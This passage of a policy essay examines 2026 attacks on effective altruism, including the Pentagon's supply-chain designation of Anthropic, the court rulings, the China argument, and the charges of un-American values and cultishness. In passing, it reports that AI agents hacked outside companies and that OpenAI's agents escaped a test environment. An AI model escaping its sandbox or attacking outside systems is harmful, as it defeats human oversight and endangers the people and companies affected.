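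A milder version of both accusations could also be true of a single person. Amodei believes that AI is dangerous and that a careful company does far more good at the frontier. Anyone who holds both beliefs will find a safety reason for almost anything that helps Anthropic grow, including a bill that makes its products hard to block, so he needn't be lying when he gives one. Thousands of other people at the company and the movement's largest donors have shares that give them a reason to find the same argument convincing.

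This version is harder to refute than Andreessen's because sincere warnings support it as much as insincere ones would. It can still be tested on decisions where safety and profit conflict. Amodei lists several in which Anthropic gave up money. The draft bill is a decision in which it did not, and it matters more than most of the others because it would have limited the government's power to overrule the company when the company's judgement was wrong.

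## The charge that effective altruism endangers national security

The Trump administration has accused effective altruism of endangering the country on two different grounds. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Anthropic was using the philosophy as cover for an attempt to control the military. In September officials said the movement's warnings about AI would let China overtake the United States.

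### What the Pentagon demanded and Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without human control.

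In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also said AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

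A supplier is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable enough for a task. Anthropic's objection to surveillance is partly about reliability, but it is also a political judgement about what the law should forbid, which a company has much less authority to make for a government.

On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand was not aimed at Anthropic alone. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide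 Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's top research official, had been negotiating with him by email since December. Michael responded to the refusal on social media by calling Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

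### Hegseth's post of 27 February

Hegseth used the phrase "sanctimonious rhetoric" on X on 27 February, a little over an hour after President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and did not mention effective altruism. Forlini quotes Hegseth's phrase without a date alongside Pentagon posts from September 2026, so a reader could easily mistake it for part of the same campaign.

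Hegseth accused Anthropic and Amodei of trying to strong-arm the military and of "duplicity" that was "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He referred to the company's "defective altruism" and claimed that its "true objective" was to "seize veto power" over military operations. He then directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every military contractor from doing any business with it.

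The label let Hegseth avoid addressing Anthropic's stated reasons, which he had called understandable three days before. If the company's talk of safety is only a cover for ideology, nobody has to ask whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. The label also made a disagreement over two contract terms sound like a plot. Hegseth quoted nothing from Anthropic that appealed to effective altruism. In his refusal, Amodei had appealed to democratic values and the limits of the technology, and said that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

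Hegseth had some basis for associating Anthropic with effective altruism, since many of the company's early employees came from the movement. But people with no tie to the movement also want humans to control weapons. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds the Pentagon, called both of Anthropic's limits "commonsense policies" in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (Coons, 2026).

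Michael later made a better version of the complaint about ideology that did not rely on the movement's name. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document setting out the values it should have. Michael told CNBC that this gave Claude a "different policy preference" and could leave soldiers with "ineffective weapons", according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. Training does affect what a model will do. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. The Pentagon, however, used a version made for national security work and tests each new model before approving it.

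### Should a supplier set terms for the military?

The administration argues first that the president and Congress should determine what the armed forces may do, because voters elected them and nobody elected Amodei. It also argues that if every supplier added its own exceptions to the law, commanders would have to keep track of dozens of private policies in the middle of a war.

Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to cross one of its red lines. This is the most alarming claim in the government's case, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to decide. Lin found that Michael was describing an offer to allow exceptions to the terms, and saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But the company would still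 decide when to grant exceptions.

The Pentagon also worried about what Anthropic might do next. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to the operation. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

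Anthropic can't switch off or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and by the time of Lin's ruling, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had such access. But the Pentagon will want new versions, and Anthropic trains every one. A military that depends on models from a company it distrusts has a real problem, even if none of the existing models contains a trap.

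These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed that. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions since 2024, and NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that it says it does not intend to use Claude for either restricted purpose. The Pentagon can fairly reply that it shouldn't have to promise this to a vendor. But neither the argument about democracy nor the one about trust justifies forbidding a military supplier, such as a company that sells boots to the army, from using Claude for its accounting.

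### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in San Francisco | Court of appeals in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed after a 2010 Senate report on attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
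| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked Trump's and Hegseth's measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Final ruling | 27 August: set the designation aside | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| On free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |

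The difference between the laws explains much of the split. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He added that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber", so Anthropic's control over future versions was enough to create a risk.

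Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive acts of subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. In April, after the court refused to suspend the designation, *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* in the conservative magazine National Review had called the label "plain old bullying".

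The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, and not because they were applying different laws. Lin treated Hegseth's sentence about effective altruism as evidence of illegal retaliation. She also relied on the timing of the ban, one day after Amodei's public refusal, and on a memo in which Michael complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion.

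The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. But Lin's account better explains why the president and the defence secretary announced the punishment on social media before officials had completed the required findings, and why Hegseth's ban covered business unrelated to the military.

Neither court found that effective altruism threatens national security. Katsas's reasoning would apply equally to a company with the same contract terms and no connection to the movement.

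On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case was still open in mid-November, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

### September 2026, day by day

The attacks in September concerned the pace of AI development and had little to do with the disputed contract.

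- **8 September:** Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning about AI.
- **By about 13 September:** Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have all called for slower AI development. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, say the calls followed several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies.
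- **14 September:** Trump tells Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Pentagon posts "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X at about 12:30 p.m. in Washington, judging by the time that X encodes in each post's identifying number. About five hours later the same account shares remarks by Michael on Fox News, where he says the push for AI safety comes from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.
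- **14–15 September:** On social media, Trump compares fears about AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, as Scribner reports.
- **16 September:** David Sacks supports the "hoax" claim and suggests that someone "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).
- **17 September:** Semafor reports that the administration is running a "pro-AI meme campaign" that casts effective altruists as the enemy (Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*).
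- **Week of 21 September:** A memo attacking the movement circulates in the White House.

The Pentagon's post of 14 September came from the account of its chief technology officer, a title Michael holds, so at least part of the campaign came from the office that had negotiated with Anthropic and written the case for banning it. It is less clear whether the White House told Michael's staff what to post. Trump, Michael and Sacks said similar things within three days, but officials who had read the same news and wanted to please the president might have done so without coordinating. A political adviser to Trump who didn't work at the White House wrote its memo, which suggests that some of the material came from outside the government.

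Private groups were attacking AI safety as well. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), a critic of the AI industry argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted much of the criticism on X that month. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published later by the same outlet, Model Republic, gives firmer evidence of paid promotion. It found that more than 80 influencers had probably received money to share largely pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts weren't labelled as advertisements, but one was, and it named Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future. The payments had been going on for more than a year, so they don't explain the government's sudden interest in September, and they aren't evidence that officials ran the campaigns.

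### The argument from competition with China

The administration's argument about China has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will largely decide whether the United States or China is the stronger power.
2. If the United States slows its AI development, China will take the lead.
3. Effective altruists want the United States to slow down.
4. So effective altruism endangers the United States.

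The first premise is plausible. Agencies that already use Claude for intelligence work and cyber operations have reason to think that better models will give them an advantage over China. But an official who believes this can't easily dismiss the dangers of AI as a hoax, since a technology powerful enough to decide a contest between nuclear states could also do terrible harm by accident. The official could consistently believe that AI will be decisive and that people will always control it, as they have controlled nuclear weapons, but would then need to explain how people will keep control, particularly after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July.

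Whether the second premise holds depends on how long the slowdown lasts and who takes part. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. If it stopped alone while China continued at its present speed, a six-week pause would leave it about six and a half months ahead, and a one-year pause would put it four months behind. If both countries stopped for a year, the United States would keep its eight-month lead. The essay that campaigners were showing reporters in July proposed an agreement of this kind, with checks to make sure both sides complied.

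Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown too, according to Forlini. The best reason to reject one is that China could secretly break the agreement, which would make it worse for the United States than no agreement. Nobody has yet inspected another country's AI development on the scale a slowdown would require. Officials who make this argument disagree with supporters of an agreement about whether inspections would work, and they can do so without questioning anyone's patriotism.

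The United States could also lose its lead if China steals its technology or buys the chips it needs from American companies. Parts of the movement have sided with the hawks on both issues. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports, and the movement's main funder helped pay for a RAND centre that published a report on protecting AI models from theft. The paid influencers that Model Republic identified shared attacks on doomers and articles defending chip sales to China. Anyone whose main concern is competition with China has at least as much reason to worry about those sales as about effective altruism.

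### Who wants AI to slow down?

Effective altruists don't agree on the third premise. Many work for companies building AI as fast as they can, which is why Williams, who wants development stopped, doesn't trust the movement to stop it.

Effective altruists also disagree about the military. When someone posted Hegseth's attack to the movement's forum, in a thread titled *Department of War*, one member replied that they had "never been more proud" to belong. Another argued that the United States should have autonomous weapons if undemocratic countries were going to have them, but thought the ban on Anthropic was unjustified. A third pointed out that Anthropic did not object in principle to "killbots" and was only saying the technology wasn't ready. These comments are too few to show how common each view is.

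Support for restraint also extends well beyond the movement. Two directors with ties to effective altruism helped fire Altman, but he too called for slower development in September. So did Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025) lists the Republican senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among those raising alarms about AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that in May 2026 more than 60 people loyal to Trump, including Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before companies release them.

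The group behind that letter, Humans First, has roots in effective altruism, so the letter isn't wholly independent of the movement. The signatures still show some outside support, because effective altruists could hardly tell Bannon what to sign. Requiring government approval also differs from a slowdown, although it would probably delay some releases.

Anthropic's narrower position had a similar range of backers in the appeals court. Retired senior military officers, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who filed briefs supporting the company. They may have cared more about free speech, or the limits of the defence secretary's power, than about AI safety.

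Nobody can count everyone who supports restraint and has no link to effective altruism, but they seem to far outnumber effective altruists. About 10,000 people have signed Giving What We Can's pledge. If the *Politico* poll that Forlini cites is right, 63% of Americans, or roughly 170 million adults, think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Some of them will want development to continue anyway, perhaps because they fear China more. Even if only one in a hundred wanted it to slow down, that would be about 1.7 million people, or 170 times the number who have signed the pledge.

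The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. People who campaign for a policy that would weaken the country's position are usually called opponents, just as supporters of a smaller defence budget are, and a democracy lets them make their case.

The administration could answer that this contest is unusual because campaigners can frighten voters and legislators in America but have no such influence in Beijing, so even sincere warnings may end up restraining only the United States. This is a strong argument against anyone who wants American companies to stop whatever China does, as some of the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters may, but a weak one against people who want a mutual agreement or want companies to test their models more carefully before release. It also leaves out the chance that the warnings are right. If an uncontrolled AI could attack the United States,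 preventing that is also a matter of national security, and the government has to weigh that danger against the danger of falling behind.

### When the accuser is also the customer

A government that calls Anthropic a front for effective altruism can damage its reputation, as a magazine could, but it can also take away the company's contracts and frighten its other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic after the February announcements, expressing what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It made that estimate for a lawsuit, which gave it an incentive to choose a high figure. Its sale of shares in November suggests that investors expected it to survive,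 though a startup that depended on government contracts might not have survived similar measures.

Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process". A group of 38 people who work on AI said the measures could discourage experts who understand its dangers from discussing them openly.

Courts shouldn't police officials' opinions of a philosophy, but an official's criticism is weaker evidence of danger when he is also using threats to win a negotiation. Hegseth's two threats in February were hard to reconcile, because one of them, invoking the Defense Production Act, would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 2 March Michael called the company an "unacceptable national security threat" in his memo, yet two days later he sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think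 we are very close here." In April, the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

The government can need a product and still distrust the company that makes it, and Mythos was for defensive cybersecurity, where a refusal does less harm than in combat. This is only a partial answer because it doesn't explain Michael's email. He was negotiating over the same military uses that had supposedly made Anthropic too dangerous.

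The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" 18 days after Lin cited Hegseth's use of the movement's name as evidence of unlawful retaliation, while the appeals court was still considering the other case. A contractor that saw the post could reasonably have wondered whether employing effective altruists, or letting staff sign open letters about AI, might put its own contracts at risk.

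Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. OpenAI, which announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, would run that risk if it ever refused a demand.

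## The charge that effective altruism is a cult with un-American values

In the week of 21 September 2026, while officials were arguing that effective altruism would hand the AI race to China, a memo attacking the movement's morals circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it for Axios, report that its author, an outside political adviser, intended it for President Trump. The adviser calls effective altruism a cultish fringe group that "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser also claims that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens", "shrimp over families" and "future hypothetical people over the living", and are now preparing to put "possible machine minds over Americans".

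Effective altruists do care about everything on that list. With the word "over", the adviser also claims that they rank some of their concerns above others, and the movement's spending is a good first check on that claim. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that organisations in and around the movement moved about $2 billion to charities in 2025. The amounts below are based on his rough percentages.

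| Cause | Share | Amount in 2025 | The memo's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | $1 billion | "Foreigners over citizens" |
| Catastrophic risks, including AI | 30% | $600 million | "Future hypothetical people over the living" |
| Animal welfare | 10% | $200 million | "Shrimp over families" |
| Climate change | 5% | $100 million | None |
| Other or unknown | 5% | $100 million | None |

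Moore works for Giving What We Can and made the breakdown with help from Claude. His figures imply that Coefficient Giving spent about $350 million on global health, more than twice what Jacobin counted for the same year. It is also hard to decide which funders to include in the total because, as a commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) points out, all sorts of funders support charities that effective altruists would recommend. The table is reliable enough to show that global health gets the most money, but not much else.

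### Foreigners over citizens

Effective altruists think a person's welfare counts the same wherever that person lives. Most of their health money goes abroad because bednets can save a life for about $5,000 in a poor country, and opportunities that cheap are very rare in a rich one. Malaria was GiveWell's largest area of grantmaking in 2025 (GiveWell 2026). When the Trump administration cut foreign aid that year, GiveWell approved 25 grants worth $53 million to meet urgent needs the cuts had created.

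The memo is therefore right about who benefits from the health money but wrong about why. A charity that could save American lives for $5,000 each would rank alongside bednet charities. The movement also funds work that protects Americans directly, such as the $4.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, and preventing an AI catastrophe would protect Americans too.

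### Shrimp over families

Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that effective altruists support, says that farms raise about 440 billion shrimp a year, more than five times the number of all farmed land animals. It believes that shrimp can suffer, and objects to dirty water, overcrowding, painful slaughter and the removal of their eyestalks. One of its programmes supplies equipment that stuns shrimp before slaughter. Animal Charity Evaluators estimates in *Shrimp Welfare Project* that the programme spares 10,000 shrimp a worse death for every dollar, but says this estimate is very uncertain.

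On that estimate, the $5,000 that saves one life through bednets would spare 50 million shrimp a worse death. A donor who values sparing one shrimp at more than a fifty-millionth of the value of saving a child should then choose the shrimp. Hardly anyone can reliably judge whether a fifty-millionth is too high or too low, and many people would reject the method rather than let a child die because of such a guess. The slogan is crude, but this is a real problem for anyone who tries to compare all kinds of suffering on one scale.

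Few effective altruists have acted on the calculation. According to the Charity Commission's *Financial history SHRIMP WELFARE PROJECT LTD*, the Shrimp Welfare Project took in £2.24 million (about $2.9 million) in the year to March 2025 and spent £593,000. Global health got about $345 for each dollar the charity received. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 80–90% of the charity's funding, let its grant run out at the end of 2025, and another donor agreed to cover the gap for a year.

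Effective altruists also debate shrimp welfare in public. *Shrimp Welfare Project's 100B ambition* announces two debates in late 2025. In one, Peter Singer was to moderate while Jeff Sebo and Lyman Stone argued over whether donating to help shrimp is a good idea. The other set the shrimp charity against GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor families, a choice close to the one in the memo's phrase "shrimp over families."

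### Future people over the living

The longtermist argument does give enormous weight to people who don't exist yet. William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, attacks it in Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, citing longtermists' figure of more than 10⁵⁸ possible future beings, some of them digital. If the future could hold that many, almost any chance of helping them outweighs the interests of people alive now. A project that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, about 125 million times the number of people now alive, but no one could tell whether a project had lowered the risk by so little. A donor who took the arithmetic literally could justify neglecting every living person, and "future hypothetical people over the living" would describe that donor fairly.

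It describes the movement much less accurately. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* found its sample of effective altruists "lukewarm" about longtermism, based mainly on whether they thought the shift towards longtermist causes was good and whether those causes should be the movement's main focus. The $600 million for catastrophic risks pays for work against disasters, such as pandemics, whose first victims would be people alive today.

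Concern for future generations is also an odd thing to call un-American. The preamble to the Constitution lists securing liberty to "ourselves and our Posterity" among the document's aims. The framers presumably weren't thinking of 10⁵⁸ digital beings, so a conservative can honour posterity and still think longtermists take concern for the future much too far.

### Machine minds over Americans

The adviser was right that the welfare of machines is "on the current agenda". Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* supports research and public education on whether AI systems could be conscious, and had about $2.5 million of vetted projects waiting for donors. Longview's *Request for Proposals* (2026) invited work on the moral status and "legal position" of AI systems. This gives some basis to the memo's warning about protections like civil rights for "digital minds". Typical grants would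 range from $50,000 to $2 million, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Longview Philanthropy Opens Applications for Digital Minds Research, AI Ethics Grants*.

Interest in digital minds has been growing. Rethink Priorities, a research group in the movement, has built a model that combines several theories of consciousness to assess AI systems, and has estimated how many digital minds might exist by 2050. *Digital Minds in 2025* describes a consortium of three funders that pays for fellowships and applied projects. The review also says Good Ventures now appears open to supporting such work.

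Someone can study whether machines suffer without preferring them to Americans, much as a vet can study whether an operation hurts a dog. If machines can suffer, people will have to decide how much their pain matters. The memo warns that effective altruists will count it equally with human pain, and Dan Hendrycks worries that those who care only about total welfare might. But the movement spends far more on keeping AI under human control than on studying machine suffering, which suggests that it doesn't want to put machines first.

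### The "Anthropic knot"

The adviser names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who "built" the movement's network. The memo calls their ties to it, including Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, "the Anthropic knot". The ties exist, but the memo exaggerates Dario Amodei's place in the movement. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the movement's forum. Both Amodeis deny being effective altruists.

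The rest of the memo better explains why Amodei made a good target. Its author holds abortion, veganism and the overvaluing of animals against the movement but, as Curi and Caputo note, doesn't directly tie any of them to him. Readers can make the connection themselves because the list and his name appear in the same document. This is guilt by association, and it worked on an audience that already found him strange. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting with the president because, one of them said, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

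Three days after Axios described the memo, it reported on another attempt to turn Trump against Amodei. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) describes a briefing in the style of "Trump Talk" that was meant to make Amodei look bad.

### Do family and nation come first?

Thibeau makes a much better case than the memo. His essay came out in July 2026, about two months earlier, and Pirate Wires (2026) reprinted it. He begins with a parent whose daughter's smile is dearer to them than a stranger's, and thinks the parent is right to feel that way. His argument goes roughly as follows:

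1. People owe special duties to their children, neighbours and fellow citizens because of who those people are to them.
2. Effective altruism holds that every sentient being, wherever and whenever it lives, has the same moral claim on everyone.
3. It must therefore treat love of one's own as an "evolutionary defect".
4. Effective altruists are gaining great wealth and influence over a powerful technology.
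5. If they act on their philosophy, they will dissolve America "in the name of humanity".

He supports this with an idea from *After Virtue*, in which the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that modern bureaucrats base their authority on a claim to neutral expertise. Thibeau thinks effective altruists do the same when they turn every good into a number, such as dollars per life saved. He is right that someone has to decide what to count, even if the resulting numbers look neutral. For example, no calculation can establish that a shrimp's pain belongs on the same scale as a child's life.

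Singer made the classic argument for the other side in 1972 and restated it in October 2026 in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, a newsletter reply to the administration. He argues that anyone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should go in after the child, even if it ruins their shoes. Bednets let people in rich countries save a distant child at a modest cost, so in his view these people are constantly passing up similar chances to save a life. He adds that donors have sent $1.4 billion to charities assessed by evaluators such as GiveWell, and that the money should save more than 340,000 lives, which works out to about $4,100 a life.

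Singer's pond example shows that strangers have a strong claim on us when we can help them at little sacrifice. Thibeau can accept this and still deny that their claim equals his daughter's. The hard case for Singer is a parent who can save either one daughter or two strangers. Strict impartiality seems to favour the strangers, but almost nobody believes the parent should choose them. Singer doesn't address this problem in his reply to the administration. He also dismisses "shrimp over families" in a sentence, which is a pity because he wrote *Animal Liberation* and could have defended concern for shrimp.

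Utilitarians answer that children do best when particular adults feel responsible for them, so a world in which parents favour their own children contains more welfare, and an impartial observer would want parents to do so. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that a man who saves his wife because she is his wife and because morality permits it in such cases has had "one thought too many". On the utilitarian account, parents do the right thing, but for a reason that many of them would find chilling.

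The conflict is smaller in practice than in theory. In his original essay, Singer asked people to keep giving until they would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance, and by that standard a $5,000 family holiday is very hard to defend. Giving What We Can asks for 10% of income, the same share as a traditional church tithe, and leaves members free to spend the rest on their daughters. This limit is a compromise with ordinary life, and the theory doesn't really explain it. Thibeau's objection is therefore stronger against the philosophy than against most people who have signed the pledge.

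Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) links to Thibeau's essay with a line about "a movement that asks americans to care less about america". This is partly right, because a donor with a fixed budget who starts funding bednets will give less to American charities. But the donor is spending private money, whereas a government taxes its citizens and acts in their name, so it owes them things that it doesn't owe foreigners. An effective altruist can agree with that. The disagreement becomes political when effective altruists campaign for more foreign aid, because they are then asking other taxpayers to pay.

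Thibeau also wants Congress to make AI companies' philanthropic backers disclose their grants. Companies that sell AI to the government would have to disclose the values they train into it, submit to audits and certify that the AI will carry out lawful orders "without an engineer's veto". He would also favour models that anyone can download and test. Legislators could vote on each proposal without deciding whether a stranger matters as much as a daughter. Many people who worry about AI would welcome the audits and the disclosure.

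Special duties to family are no reason to ignore the danger from AI, since a catastrophe could kill Thibeau's daughter too. For his argument to count against AI safety, he would need to show that the danger is small or that the proposed precautions would do his family more harm than good.

### Four tests for a cult

The memo's other accusation is that effective altruism is cultish. Émile Torres, on the left, calls it a "cult" outright. The word is used as an insult, but it also has a usable meaning. Roughly, a group is a cult if members can't question its leader, it controls how they live, they lose a great deal by leaving, and it punishes dissent.

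Effective altruism has famous thinkers but nobody its members must obey. Moore counts more than 70 organisations and very roughly 86,000 donors. Funding is far more centralised, since Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for about 80% of it. A charity that loses its main funder may have to close, so its staff have reason to please that funder. Many ordinary charities share this serious weakness.

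Effective altruism seems to exert little control over ordinary members. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived student club at the University of Pennsylvania, with cheap pizza, talk of careers and a president struggling with his slides. This is weak evidence, because it was only one meeting and a controlling group would be unlikely to start controlling people at the first one. Better evidence is that Giving What We Can has no donation records for most of its pledgers, since a cult that was after their money would be expected to keep them. Members' diets also vary. In the movement's 2024 survey, 25.5% were vegan and 25.4% were omnivores.

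Most people can leave effective altruism by no longer turning up. About 40% fewer people answered the 2024 survey than the 2022 one, though survey fatigue may explain some of the drop. *Building sustainable momentum*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism, reports that engagement with the centre's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. Leaving is harder for the minority who work for one of the movement's organisations, live with other members and depend on its donors. Even if nobody forbids them to leave, they could lose their job, their home and most of their friends at once.

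The movement's record on dissent is mixed. Members publish harsh criticism on its forum, including the post that accuses Anthropic of a lack of candour about its ties. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, written by an early signer of the pledge, calls the movement "entangled with cults". But the movement's leaders discounted the warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried in 2018. The movement seems to tolerate arguments about ideas much better than complaints about a powerful donor.

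On these tests effective altruism as a whole is not a cult, although its most committed members belong to a close-knit community with some of the same risks. Greg Epstein, a chaplain at Harvard, uses a looser standard. He said it would not take much more for Eliezer Yudkowsky's Rationalists, who overlap with effective altruists, to be a cult. SFist quotes him as saying that cultish religions get people to ignore present problems and focus on "some fantastical future". The Rationalists also recite Yudkowsky's writings and sing together at the winter solstice. These practices suggest something like a religion, but many religions let their members argue and leave. Epstein's point about the future also assumes that the danger from AI is fantastical, which is the question in dispute.

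### Leverage Research and the Zizians

Two smaller groups come much closer to the ordinary meaning of "cult". Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2011 to study psychology and ways of improving the world. It organised an early Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, and some people worked both there and at the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2021, two years after the original organisation broke up, a former member, Zoe Curzi, published an account of psychological harm at Leverage. She described long sessions in which people probed one another's minds, and a belief that the group had a special role in saving the world. Other former members remembered it more fondly.

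Leverage is the better of the two examples for critics, because it helped build the movement's early community. But it had its own leader, theories and staff, and most effective altruists never had anything to do with it. Curzi's account is good evidence that an organisation close to the movement could put unhealthy pressure on young idealists, but it provides little evidence about the tens of thousands of people who give to bednet charities.

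The Zizians were more dangerous and further removed from effective altruism. They were a small group led by a person known as Ziz, and its members met through the Rationalists before breaking with them. Thibeau links the group to six killings since 2022. According to SFist, Anna Salamon, who runs a Rationalist training organisation called the Center for Applied Rationality, said that Ziz "manipulated" isolated and vulnerable people, partly by depriving them of food and sleep. If she is right, the Zizians meet at least the leadership and control tests for a cult.

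Thibeau presents the killings, along with an essay by Yudkowsky, as the movement's argument taken to its "violent conclusion". The killings and the essay have little in common. Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. The New Atlantis, which counts him among effective altruism's leaders, describes this as a way to enforce global limits on AI. The proposal is frightening, but it concerns how governments should enforce a rule, as they already threaten force over nuclear weapons, and it does not justify killings by private citizens.

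Salamon acknowledged that Rationalist gatherings had unwittingly been an ideal place for such a group to form, an admission more damaging than Thibeau's comparison. Yudkowsky said that early Rationalists thought it important to tolerate weird people, and that some of those people "turned out to be genuinely crazy". A community that welcomes strange ideas and tells newcomers that the world may be at stake needs to notice when someone starts using those ideas to control others, and so do effective altruists who share houses and friends with the Rationalists.

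### Politics and demographics

The memo has better support for describing the movement as out of touch with much of America than for describing it as a cult. Forlini cites the 2024 survey, in which 70% of members placed themselves on the left or centre left. Another 11.9% were in the centre, 7.3% were libertarian, and only 4.5% were on the right or centre right. Members were 68.8% male and 75% white, and their average age was 32.4. About 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

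These figures come from 2,078 people around the world, so they don't describe American members alone. Nobody knows how well the sample represents the movement, and people who are less involved were probably less likely to answer. But the sample would have to be extremely biased to hide a large conservative wing.

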